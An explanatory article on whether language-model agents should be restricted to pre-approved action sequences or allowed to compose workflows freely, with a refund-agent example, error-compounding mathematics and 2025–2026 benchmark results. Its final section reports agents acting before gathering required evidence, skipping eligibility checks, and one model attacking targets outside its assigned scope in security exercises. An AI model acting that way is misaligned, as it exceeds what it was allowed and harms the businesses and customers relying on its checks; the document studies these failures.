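# Constraining language-model agents to valid action sequences versus allowing free composition of workflows

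## What counts as a valid action sequence, and who chooses the next step?

A language-model agent uses a large language model, a system trained to continue text, to choose actions outside the conversation, such as querying a database, moving money or sending an email. Its designers must decide how much of that choice to leave to the model. Some restrict the agent to sequences of actions that people or programs have approved beforehand. Others let the model decide at run time which actions to combine and in what order, an approach called free composition, and rely on catching or absorbing the mistakes. The case for restriction often starts from the claim that a system that picks actions by probability must sometimes pick an invalid one. "Invalid" covers several different failures, which need to be distinguished to judge that claim or either design.

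### From text to action

A language model produces only text. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes the step from text to action as a contract. The developer lists the available operations, called tools, and the format of their inputs. The model writes a structured request, and ordinary code executes it.

For example, a shop wants an agent to handle refunds. It gives the agent four tools, `look_up_order`, `check_eligibility`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. Its one rule is that the agent may refund an order only after a successful eligibility check on that order. A customer writes that the kettle in order 1042 arrived broken. The agent then runs in a loop.

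1. The shop's software sends the model the customer's message, along with descriptions of the four tools.
2. The model writes a line such as `look_up_order(order_id="1042")`.
3. The software reads that line as a tool call, queries the database and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The model, given the longer conversation, writes another call or a final reply. A reply with no call in it ends the loop.

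OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle and includes refunding a lost order among its examples of what a tool might do. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into a model, a tool runner that executes calls and holds their state (here, the shop's records), and a runtime that turns the model's text into calls and the results back into text. The model can't affect the customer's money until its text has passed through the runtime, so a developer can place a checker there to accept or reject a proposed action before it runs.

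### Policy, support and specification

The action space is the set of all actions the agent could express, valid or not. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) divides it into text replies and tool calls. For the refund agent, it contains every call to the four tools with every possible order number and amount, including refunds on orders nobody placed.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action given everything it has seen so far. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, write it as $\pi(a \mid h)$, the probability of action $a$ given the history $h$ of earlier observations and actions. In a language model this probability arises indirectly. The model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are fragments of words, and so to whole strings of them. *DORA Explorer* (2026) treats the parsing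 step as a function $\psi$ from strings to actions, and the probability of an action is then the total over all the strings that parse to it:

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_{y:\,\psi(y)=a} p(y \mid h)$$

Some strings parse to nothing the software can execute, and *DORA Explorer* marks those as invalid.

The support of the policy is the set of actions to which it gives a probability above zero in a given situation. The specification is the set of written rules (grammar, types, order of steps, permissions) that fixes which actions are valid there. If $V(h)$ stands for the valid actions after history $h$, the invalid-action probability at that step is

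$$\varepsilon(h) = \sum_{a \notin V(h)} \pi(a \mid h)$$

Suppose that after looking up order 1042, the model assigns probability 0.95 to an eligibility check, 0.03 to an email asking for a photograph, and 0.02 to an immediate refund. All three actions are in the support, but only the refund breaks the rule, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.02. After a successful check, the same refund call is valid. A shop that refunds small purchases without question would have a different specification, under which the immediate refund would also be valid. Whether an action is valid therefore depends on both the history before it and the specification.

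The agent's policy also depends on its scaffold, the surrounding software for prompting, tool routing and orchestration. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) expresses the overall policy as a function of two parts, one from the model and one from the scaffold. The shop's model can assign a 2% probability to an early refund while the agent assigns it zero, because the scaffold always blocks that call.

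An action sequence is the ordered list of actions an agent takes in one run. It is valid if every action was valid when the agent took it. Checking only the result can miss an invalid sequence, as Mohammadi (2026) shows in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated support desk. The desk's refund tool will pay out on an order whose eligibility nobody checked, "exactly as a real payments API would". When the agent skips the check on a full-price refund, the customer still gets the right amount and the same reply, word for word. A language model asked to judge runs from the request and the reply alone flagged 34% to 76% of the faults in the four categories that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

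### Four kinds of validity

A proposed action can have invalid syntax, use the wrong types, come at the wrong point in the sequence, or fail to match what the user wanted. A program can check syntax, types and order if someone has written the rules correctly, but it cannot in general check whether an action matches the user's intent.

Syntax is easy to check. If the model leaves out the closing bracket of `issue_refund(order_id="1042", amount=40)`, a parser rejects the line without any information about how shops work.

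Checking types also requires knowing which tools exist and which arguments each accepts. A model may call `refund_customer`, which the shop never defined, or pass `amount="lots"`. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) describes a short procedure for catching such errors. It looks up the tool's name in a registry (a fixed list of approved building blocks), rejects any argument the tool does not declare, rejects the call if a required argument is missing, and then tests each value against its declared type and range. The procedure needs no access to the model or knowledge of earlier steps, but it enforces any mistake in the registry, such as a wrong type declared for `amount`.

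Whether a call comes at the right point in the sequence depends on the history of earlier calls. The benchmark *CostBench* (2025) uses the term "inaccessible call" for a call to a real tool whose required inputs earlier steps have not yet produced. The refund rule requires that the eligibility check came earlier, that it succeeded and that it concerned the same order. A checker that only searched the log for `check_eligibility` would let an agent check order 1042 and refund order 1043. Kamath and colleagues wrote a comparable rule for a retail agent, which must identify the customer before it opens an order. Their rule requires that the identification succeeded, that the order exists and that it belongs to the person identified. Another of their rules allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card. To enforce it, the checker reads the shop's records, since the history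 of calls may not contain the original method.

Agents also omit calls far more often than they make the right calls in the wrong sequence, so "order" is a slightly misleading name for what they get wrong here. In *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents follow written manuals, 76% of failures involved a missing call that the manual required or that an ordering rule depended on. Only 2% involved the right calls in the wrong sequence. In the shop, a refund with no check at all is therefore a much greater concern than a check that comes after the refund.

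That leaves intent. A customer with two open orders writes "please refund my order", and the agent checks and refunds the wrong one. The calls parse, the types are right, and the check precedes the refund. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, reports that models tend to fill in a missing value with a plausible one instead of asking, so this is no contrived case. Iyer gives the reason why a check on names and types cannot help: when the model names one tool but means another, and the arguments happen to suit both, the call is indistinguishable from a correct one. In the shop, `look_up_order` and `check_eligibility` each take a single order number, and no schema can reveal that the model wrote one and needed the other. (Iyer is candid that this follows directly from the definitions and is no deep theorem.)

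People can convert some of the user's intent into rules, and Mohammadi's experiment suggests how much. Mohammadi planted six types of fault, 50 of each, in correct runs and applied a checker with eight rules. The checker caught every refund without an eligibility check, every refund of an unauthorised amount, every invented product code and every run that stopped early. It missed all 50 runs in which the agent fetched the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy, and all 50 in which the reply contained an invented promise. An extra rule requiring a set sequence of tools caught all 50 redundant fetches, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a live agent that the original eight rules had passed.

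The invented promises got through because none of the eight rules checks prose. A second language model could check it, and *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) does use a prompted model to sort failed runs into technical errors, wrong tools and wrong values. But in Mohammadi's test, a model with 14 billion parameters, told to check every step, flagged one of four invented promises every time and the other three only once in 42 runs. That model is small by 2026 standards, and a stronger one may well do better. Its judgment of intent would still be less definitive than the result of a parser or type check.

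Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by shrinking the action space. OpenAI's guide suggests that if the software already has the order number from an earlier menu, the refund tool should take no arguments and the code should supply the number. The model then can't use the tool to refund a different order.

### Who chooses the next step

The common vocabulary for this question dates from December 2024, when Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang published Anthropic's *Building effective agents*. They use "workflows" for systems that run models and tools "through predefined code paths", and "agents" for systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The software developer Simon Willison, in a comment of the same title, welcomed the post because most people who said "agent" assumed that everyone else shared their definition. The terms were still in use in 2026,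 when *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adapted its workflow patterns from Anthropic's and *CB-Orchestrator* divided the field into agentic workflows and autonomous agents.

The word "workflow" can mislead because it has two senses. As Schluntz and Zhang use it, it implies that people fixed the path in advance. More broadly, a workflow is any multi-step plan that sets out the order, branches and data flow, whoever wrote it. Models can write workflows in this broader sense, and the dispute over free composition is about whether to let them.

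The two categories are also the ends of a range. At the constrained end, fixed code chooses every step. The shop's program looks up the order, checks eligibility, issues a refund if the check succeeds, and sends an email. The model only extracts the order number from the customer's message and writes the text of the email. A developer can trace both branches of this program and prove, before it runs, that no refund precedes a successful check. A verified path is an action sequence that has been proven correct in advance in this way. *Agentic AI for Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) uses this design to automate simulations of debris flows, because a model choosing the steps would have to rediscover the correct sequence on every run and could each time make errors in steps that should always happen.

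In a looser design, the model chooses among branches that the code allows. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) gives the example of a program that asks the model which stage should come next and then branches on the answer. After the lookup, the refund agent might be allowed to check eligibility or ask the customer for a photograph, but not to call `issue_refund`. Software can enforce this restriction by masking, which sets the probability of the excluded options to zero before the choice and rescales the rest. According to *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026), popular frameworks represent these systems as a fixed graph whose nodes are agents, tools, human checkpoints and routers that select the next branch. The developer defines the graph, and a model may choose which branch to follow.

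Further along the spectrum, the model proposes a whole plan and something else checks it before execution. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) cites ReWOO, a method in which the model drafts all the steps with placeholders for results it does not yet have. For the shop, the plan might be to look up the order, check the order it returns, and refund it if the check succeeds. Because the plan is written before any money moves, a program can inspect it and a supervisor can approve it.

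At the free end, the model chooses an action, sees the result and then chooses the next action. Nowaczyk's example is ReAct, a method that alternates written reasoning with tool calls. Schluntz and Zhang call a system that works this way an agent, and recommend it for open-ended problems where nobody can specify the steps in advance. *LLM-as-Code*, which argues for keeping control in ordinary code, objects that such an agent "can do anything but guarantees nothing". Refund handling doesn't obviously belong at either end. Schluntz and Zhang mention refund requests as something a workflow can route to a specialised process, but later list issuing refunds among the actions of an open-ended support agent.

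Actual products can be hard to place on this range. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a feature that lets a model write a short JavaScript program with loops, conditions and several tool calls, which is fairly pure free composition. But the developer decides which tools the program can call, and the guide advises checking each call's arguments and permissions and, by default, keeping actions that change records out of these programs. Kamath and colleagues go further in combining the two ends of the range by leaving the model in its loop and testing every proposed call against the history before it runs. A refund agent built this way would choose each step itself but could not refund an unchecked order.

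## Must a probabilistic policy sometimes choose an invalid action?

A probabilistic policy can avoid invalid actions entirely by giving them zero probability and choosing randomly among the valid ones.

A policy can be probabilistic without ever choosing an invalid action. Suppose the refund agent has looked up order 1042 and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to check eligibility or ask the customer for a photograph. Its choice is unpredictable, but both actions are valid, so it never issues a premature refund at this step. The invalid-action probability $\varepsilon(h)$ is zero whenever the policy gives positive probability only to actions in $V(h)$, the set of valid actions, however it divides the probability among them. The claim that a probabilistic policy must sometimes choose an invalid action needs the extra premise that the policy gives some invalid action positive probability.

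Researchers have described working probabilistic policies that never choose an invalid action. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) deals with environments in which an agent can descend only when it stands on a staircase and can open only a door beside it. Its policy uses masking, which gives currently invalid actions a probability of exactly zero, and the agent still chooses at random among the rest. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) does the same with a language model that can act in several external environments as well as write text. That policy can choose only among the actions available in the active environment. Both policies need a correct list of valid actions to rule out invalid ones.

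### Why an unrestricted language model can always err

A language model with no such restriction is in a different position. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial that also uses a refund agent as its example, trace the calculation. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers and multiplies it by a learned matrix, which gives a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

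$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Since $e$ raised to any finite power is positive, every token gets a positive probability. A token that scores 20 points below the favourite still gets about two billionths of the favourite's probability. (Computer arithmetic rounds the very smallest values to zero, so strictly this holds for the formula and only nearly for the machine.)

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every finite string has a positive probability too. That includes gibberish, and it includes a call to `issue_refund` for order 1042 before any eligibility check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible strings of 20 tokens.

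Training pushes a language model to leave a little probability on every word. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) points out that the training penalty for a word that appears in the data is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. That penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model that gave zero probability to a word in the data would incur an infinite penalty. The paper describes the result of this training as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a nearly uniform one.

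Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model giving every string a positive probability must have a positive probability of producing a falsehood. They add that these errors will be rare if that probability is small, so the rate is what needs to be worked out. The result holds whether the probability is $10^{-40}$ or 0.02. It also applies only to the model's output, so the shop's software can still block an early refund.

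### How small errors add up over a run

Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the action at step $t$ is invalid, given that every earlier action in the run was valid. A run of $n$ steps is valid if it gets through step 1, then step 2 given step 1, and so on, which gives

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ actions valid}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1-\varepsilon_t)$$

This needs no assumption that the steps are independent, because each $\varepsilon_t$ already takes the earlier steps into account. If $\varepsilon_t$ has the same value $\varepsilon$ throughout, then

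$$P(\text{at least one invalid action}) = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the chance of a run with no invalid actions is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one invalid action is about 63%. Other values of $\varepsilon$ and $n$ give the following chances.

| $\varepsilon$ per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
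| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The 63% recurs because $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ is close to $1/e$, or about 37%, whenever $n = 1/\varepsilon$. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the general bound that the chance of an error-free run is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. For example, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has slightly less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error.

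*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) emphasises that, by the same formula, small gains in step accuracy greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish once steps are already fairly reliable. Cutting $\varepsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the number of steps at which half of all runs contain an error from about 690 to about 6,900.

For a business, the relevant $n$ is usually much larger than the number of steps in one conversation. If the shop handles 1,000 refund requests a day at four steps each, its agent takes 1.46 million steps a year. With an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, the chance of at least one invalid action in that year is about 77%. The number of steps is also not fixed in advance. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into eighty.

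The weak point in these numbers is the assumption that $\varepsilon$ is constant. Suppose half the runs are easy and carry no risk, while every step of the other half carries a risk of 0.002. The average risk at the first step is still 0.001, but only 43% of thousand-step runs now contain an invalid action, because the runs that are still valid at late steps are mostly easy ones. Compounding an average single-step error rate over many steps can therefore overstate the chance of an invalid action in a long run.

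*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 completed long tasks more often than independent failures would predict. Each long task is a chain of dependent calls to software services, and each link is also tested as a separate short task. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 94.9% of the short tasks. If links failed independently, it would pass $0.949^{20}$, or about 35%, of twenty-link chains, but it passed 72.7%. The paper attributes part of the difference to grading, which covers only the final answer and state plus a few earlier checks that later links depend on, so a run can skip some intermediate checks and still pass. Counting invalid actions requires stricter grading, because a correct final result does not make an earlier invalid action valid.

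The error rate can also rise during a run. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, cites evidence that coding agents show measurable signs of strain before they fail and that failures cluster at particular stages. It treats independent compounding of errors as a useful baseline that nobody has confirmed as a law, and expects runs to go either well or very badly. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and found that the fault behind the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through. This doesn't rule out a constant error rate, because although a small constant $\varepsilon$ would put the typical first error near the middle of a failed run, a large one would put it early. Most of the faults were also poor decisions or fabrications, which need not have broken any written rule.

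### When an endless run can stay valid

An agent can run forever with a good chance of never taking an invalid action if $\varepsilon_t$ falls quickly enough that the sum $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots$ is finite.

The chance that an error occurs somewhere can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step, so

$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\varepsilon_t) \;\ge\; 1-\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\varepsilon_t$$

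If the $\varepsilon_t$ sum to 0.01, an endless run stays valid with a probability of at least 99%. If the sum is finite but larger than 1, this bound is useless by itself, but the run still has a positive chance of staying valid forever, provided no single $\varepsilon_t$ equals 1. After some step $N$ the remaining terms add up to less than one half, so a run that is valid up to $N$ has a better than even chance of staying valid. The chance of reaching $N$ without an invalid action is also positive, and so is the product of the two chances. If the sum is infinite, the inequality $1-x \le e^{-x}$ shows that the chance of a valid run falls to zero as the run gets longer.

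For example, if $\varepsilon_t = 0.001/t^2$, the sum is about 0.0016, and an endless run has at least a 99.8% chance of staying valid. If $\varepsilon_t = 0.001/t$, the sum is infinite, and an invalid action is certain to occur eventually. However, that sum grows so slowly that the chance of an error reaches one half only after more than $10^{300}$ steps, far more than any agent will take.

A fixed, unrestricted language model does not meet the condition. Its vocabulary and context window are finite, so it can receive only finitely many distinct inputs. If some invalid action is expressible after each input, softmax gives each input a positive probability $\varepsilon$ of leading to an invalid action, and the smallest of these values is a lower bound on every $\varepsilon_t$. The sum of $\varepsilon_t$ over an endless run is therefore infinite, and a model that samples from its full distribution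 forever will take an invalid action with probability 1. Avoiding this would require continually improving the system as it runs or removing the invalid actions from its support. For the finite runs that real agents make, the size of $\varepsilon$ matters far more than the fact that it is positive.

### Why greedy decoding and truncation don't settle the matter

Agents need not sample from the full distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. All three methods give many tokens a probability of exactly zero, but the tokens they keep can still include invalid ones.

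Hewitt and colleagues write truncation methods in one form. For an allowed set $A$ of tokens,

$$P_{\text{trunc}}(x) = \begin{cases} P(x)/Z & \text{if } x \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $Z$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. If $A$ held only tokens that could still lead to a valid action, $\varepsilon$ would be zero. Top-k and top-p fill $A$ by probability instead, and so does greedy decoding, which keeps one token. *Stateful CARS* (2026), which concerns agents that must obey a policy, makes the difference explicit: which continuations are valid depends on things such as the state of the rules, what the agent has observed and its remaining budget, and never on the probability the model assigns.

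We can treat each of the refund agent's actions as a single token and compare two situations. In the first, the ordinary request from before, the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the eligibility check, 0.03 to the photograph and 0.02 to the refund. In the second, a customer writes that a staff member has already approved her refund. No check has taken place, but the model assigns 0.55 to the refund, 0.40 to the check and 0.05 to the photograph.

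| Method | Ordinary request ($\varepsilon$ was 0.02) | "Already approved" ($\varepsilon$ was 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $\varepsilon$ = 0, loses the photograph | $\varepsilon$ = 1, loses both valid actions |
| Top-k, $k=2$ | $\varepsilon$ = 0, loses nothing valid | $\varepsilon$ = 0.58, loses the photograph |
| Top-p, $p=0.9$ | $\varepsilon$ = 0, loses the photograph | $\varepsilon$ = 0.58, loses the photograph |

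Truncation helps when the invalid action is unlikely. When the invalid action is the most likely one, truncation makes it even more likely, and greedy decoding makes it certain. Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution and has a similar effect, but Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Truncation Blind Spot* that temperature alone rescales probabilities without removing any token.

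Making the agent repeatable doesn't help either. Fixing the random seed lets a developer reproduce a run under matched conditions, including its errors. Hydari and Iqbal add that runs on hosted models often can't be reproduced even with a fixed seed, because request batching and small numerical differences can shift the probabilities before sampling.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem in favour of truncation. It assumes that the model never underestimates the logarithm of a token's true probability by more than $\delta$. Because probabilities add up to 1, the model then can't overestimate any token's probability by more than $1-e^{-\delta}$. Discarding every token to which the model assigns a probability below that threshold therefore removes all tokens whose true probability is zero. If the model always gives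 a token at least 95% of its true probability, the threshold is 5%.

But "true" here means the distribution of real text, which includes plenty of refunds issued without an eligibility check. A shop's rule can forbid an action that is common in writing. Finlayson and colleagues also note that if the model ranks a bad token above a good one, no threshold can drop the bad one and keep the good one. Their own method can sometimes get around this by looking for particular errors caused by the structure of the model's output layer, but it too is designed to recover the distribution of real text.

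Truncation also discards acceptable options. Hewitt and colleagues observe that after the words "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 excludes "was". Garcés Arias and colleagues used five open models to measure how many tokens truncation excludes from human-written fiction, encyclopaedia articles and news. It excluded about 18% of the tokens with $k=10$, and about 8% with $k=50$ or with $p=0.9$. These percentages may not apply to tool calls, which have a much more rigid format, but truncation can exclude a rare valid call in the same way.

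### How often must a model err?

An error with positive probability may still be very rare, but Kalai and Vempala derive a lower bound on how often a language model produces one kind of falsehood. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate what where last Tuesday, which a model cannot work out from any rule. It assumes the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text with that probability. The model's rate of false statements must be close to or above the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. The exact bound subtracts a term for miscalibration and two terms that are usually small. If half of the facts of some kind appear only once, at least about half of the model's statements of that kind will be false.

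This result doesn't cover most of what a refund agent needs. A rule about the order of actions is systematic, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts. An order number is arbitrary, but it appears in the conversation, and they also see no clear statistical argument that a model must contradict a source in its context, since a filter could compare the output with the source.

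Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalise the result to any division of plausible strings into a valid set $\mathcal{V}$ and a set of errors $\mathcal{E}$. They link generating valid strings to the simpler task of answering "is it valid?" about a given string. Their test mixes strings from the training distribution, all valid, with an equal share of errors drawn at random. The model acts as the classifier, and accepts a string if it gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test it gets wrong, and $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, then

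$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the gap between the accepted strings' probability under the model and their probability under the training distribution.

This is because twice the test error equals the fraction of errors that the classifier accepts plus the fraction of training text that it rejects. The model gives each accepted error a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so it generates accepted errors at least as often as their fraction of $\mathcal{E}$. Calibration means that the model's total probability on rejected strings is within $\delta$ of the fraction of training text rejected. Each rejected string has a model probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so valid strings contribute at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ to the model's total, and the rest must fall on errors.

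A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If the model misclassifies 10% of the test examples and is perfectly calibrated, it must generate errors at least $0.20 - 2/364$, or about 19%, of the time.

The result assumes error-free training data, which makes it conservative, since real data contain mistakes that a model can copy. It also requires $\delta$ to be small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training makes it small. If the model put too much or too little probability on the accepted strings, rescaling that probability would reduce the penalty that this stage is meant to minimize. Later stages of training have other objectives and can undo this calibration.

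Without that assumption, a model can avoid errors by abstaining. A model that always answers "I don't know" never errs, and neither does a program that answers what it can from a database or a calculator and otherwise declines. Both are badly calibrated because their output doesn't resemble the training text, so $\delta$ is large and the inequality allows an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through just the first stage of training. They attribute the persistence of errors after that stage partly to tests that give no credit for "I don't know", which make guessing always the better strategy. A refund agent can abstain by asking the customer or passing the case to a colleague. If it always did so, it would break no rules but would never issue a refund.

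For tool calls, the inequality often gives no information. In the earlier example, the refund agent has two valid actions and one invalid one after looking up the order, so $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is 2 and the right-hand side is negative. Kalai and colleagues have a separate bound for cases with exactly one valid response, and their example of it is more relevant to agents. A model that sees only the last two words cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence beginning with "He". It has to complete both in the same way, so on average at least half of its completions have the wrong pronoun. Similarly, an agent whose software has trimmed the eligibility check's result from its history cannot distinguish a case that passed from one that failed. It can avoid the error only by taking an action that is valid in both cases, such as running the check again.

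These bounds apply to the distribution that a model generates from, and none of them limits what an agent finally does. A checker or a mask changes that distribution, usually making it less like the training text, and the inequality allows that difference.

### Robots that must choose between separate routes

Kalai and colleagues mention theoretical work that finds a similar trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data either produces some invalid outputs or fails to produce the full range of valid ones. Soh and Lim (2026) prove a version of this trade-off for robots in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their result depends on the shape of the set of valid actions and needs no assumption about calibration.

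These robots run on models that turn camera images and an instruction into a movement. Many of the models start from random noise $z$ and map it to an action with a continuous function, so a small change in the noise makes a small change in the movement. A robot that has to get round a kitchen island, for example, can go left or right, but any path in between hits the island.

Suppose one value of the noise leads to a left turn and another to a right turn. An unbroken line connects the two values in the space of noise, and the function maps it to an unbroken line of actions from a valid left turn to a valid right turn. Since the two valid regions are not connected, the line of actions must pass through the forbidden region between them, so at least one value of the noise produces a collision. Soh and Lim assume that the forbidden region is open, meaning that any action in it has a small neighbourhood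 of other forbidden actions. By continuity, nearby values of the noise also lead to collisions, and the noise has a positive chance of landing among them. The policy's $\varepsilon$ is therefore above zero, and more data or better training can't bring it to zero while the policy stays continuous and still uses both routes.

In a one-dimensional example, the action is a steering value $a$, values between −1 and 1 are forbidden, and the policy computes $a = 3z$ from standard normal noise $z$. A collision occurs when $z$ lies between −1/3 and 1/3, which has a probability of about 26%. Changing the function to $a = 30z$ reduces this to about 2.7%. A steeper function crosses the gap over a smaller range of $z$, but it still has to cross it. Soh and Lim prove a general lower bound on the collision probability that depends on $W/L$, where $W$ is half the width of the gap and $L$ is the steepness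 of the function. For $a = 3z$, the bound exactly equals the collision probability. In their simulations, the error rate rose with $W/L$ and with the number of separate routes.

They describe two ways to avoid invalid actions. The policy can always go left, giving up the other route, or it can first make a discrete choice between left and right and then generate the movement. The discrete choice breaks the continuity that the proof depends on.

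A tool-using agent constantly makes discrete choices. No series of intermediate actions connects an eligibility check with an email, so an agent can put half its probability on each and none on a refund. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect invalid tool calls, though it would apply if the agent passed a task to a robot with a continuous policy. Soh and Lim warn that a discrete choice shifts the burden of avoiding errors to the component that makes the choice. They also show that a plan's chance of success is at most the product of the best chances available at each step, so a planner that is slightly unreliable at every step becomes very unreliable over a long task.

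## How often do current agents take invalid actions?

In tests published in 2025 and 2026, language-model agents usually wrote a correct tool call once they had the information it required, but they were much less reliable about when to act. In one study, of the runs in which an agent acted, between 37% and 67% involved acting before it had the required evidence. In another study, a leading model attacked targets outside its assigned scope in 29% of simulated security exercises.

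Few studies report ε, the probability of an invalid action at a single step. Most count the runs or tasks that contain at least one invalid action. Because errors compound over a run, the failure rate per run can be far higher than the rate per step.

### Malformed calls and failed tasks

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used test of whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. In late October 2026, LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a third-party page that tracks the results, listed scores from 7.2 to 77.5 out of 100 for 56 model variants. The points a model loses do not measure how often its calls are malformed, because agentic tasks such as web search and memory make up 40% of the score and multi-turn conversations another 30%, and in both a well-formed call can still be the wrong one.

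*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that malformed calls have become rare. The study tested five models, each in two scaffolds. When an agent had gathered all the evidence it needed and then acted, nine of the ten combinations made exactly the right call 93% to 100% of the time. The tenth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a general-purpose scaffold, did so 83% of the time. The failures also include wrong targets and wrong amounts, so malformed calls and invented tools spoiled at most a small share of these runs.

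The tau-bench family tests whether agents can serve customers while following a company's rules. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the original benchmark, in which an agent handles bookings, returns or exchanges for a simulated customer under written policies on matters such as refunds and change fees. Sierra, which makes the benchmarks, reported in March 2026 that leading models routinely completed over 80% of the older tasks at the first attempt. GPT-5.2 completed 25.5% of Sierra's new tau-Knowledge tasks, which require the agent to find the relevant rules in a collection of documents. The best result was about 40% even when the right documents were supplied. Qwen3.8 Max ranks first on the banking tasks, with 51.3%, in a later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, which runs such tests independently.

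One successful attempt is weak evidence of consistency, so tau-bench also reports how often an agent succeeds at all of $k$ attempts at the same task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites the original result for GPT-4o, and the leaderboard for another agent benchmark, CAR-bench, gives similar figures for newer models. The last column below shows what the all-attempts figure would be if every task were equally hard and attempts were independent.

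| Test and model | One attempt | All attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench retail, GPT-4o | 61% | 25% (of 8) | 2% |
| tau-Knowledge, GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (of 4) | 0.4% |
| CAR-bench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% (of 3) | 30% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5.2 | 68% | 53% (of 3) | 31% |

All four agents succeed repeatedly at the same task much more often than they would if their attempts were independent, so they must tend to fail on the same tasks each time. The chance of failure is low for some requests and high for others, which the average doesn't show.

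These success rates can make invalid actions look more or less common than they are. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that a task in tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, succeeds if the final database and certain statements to the customer are correct. An agent can therefore fail by giving up without breaking a rule, or pass after refunding an eligible order without checking its eligibility. However, Sierra describes a tau-Knowledge task in which skipping a required step or doing it out of order leaves the database in the wrong final state, so that test would catch some of these errors.

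### Acting before the evidence is in

SafeActBench, a benchmark by Lin and colleagues, tests whether agents establish the necessary facts before they change anything, which a check of the final state misses. It has 656 invented cases in six areas, including customer service, finance and healthcare. Each case lists the required facts, and a program reads the log of the run to see whether the agent established them. The facts must be about the item the agent changes. If the agent reads that one charge was $49.99 and then refunds a second charge of the same amount without looking it up, the refund is invalid.

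The table shows each model's results in the scaffold associated with its maker, averaged over three runs of each case. The first two columns come from 131 cases that call for a single action. The third comes from 175 cases in which the agent should investigate and then do nothing.

| Model and scaffold | Acted before evidence was complete | Correct when evidence was complete | Stopped investigating too soon |
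|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 38.8% | 100% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 45.8% | 97.2% | 29.7% |
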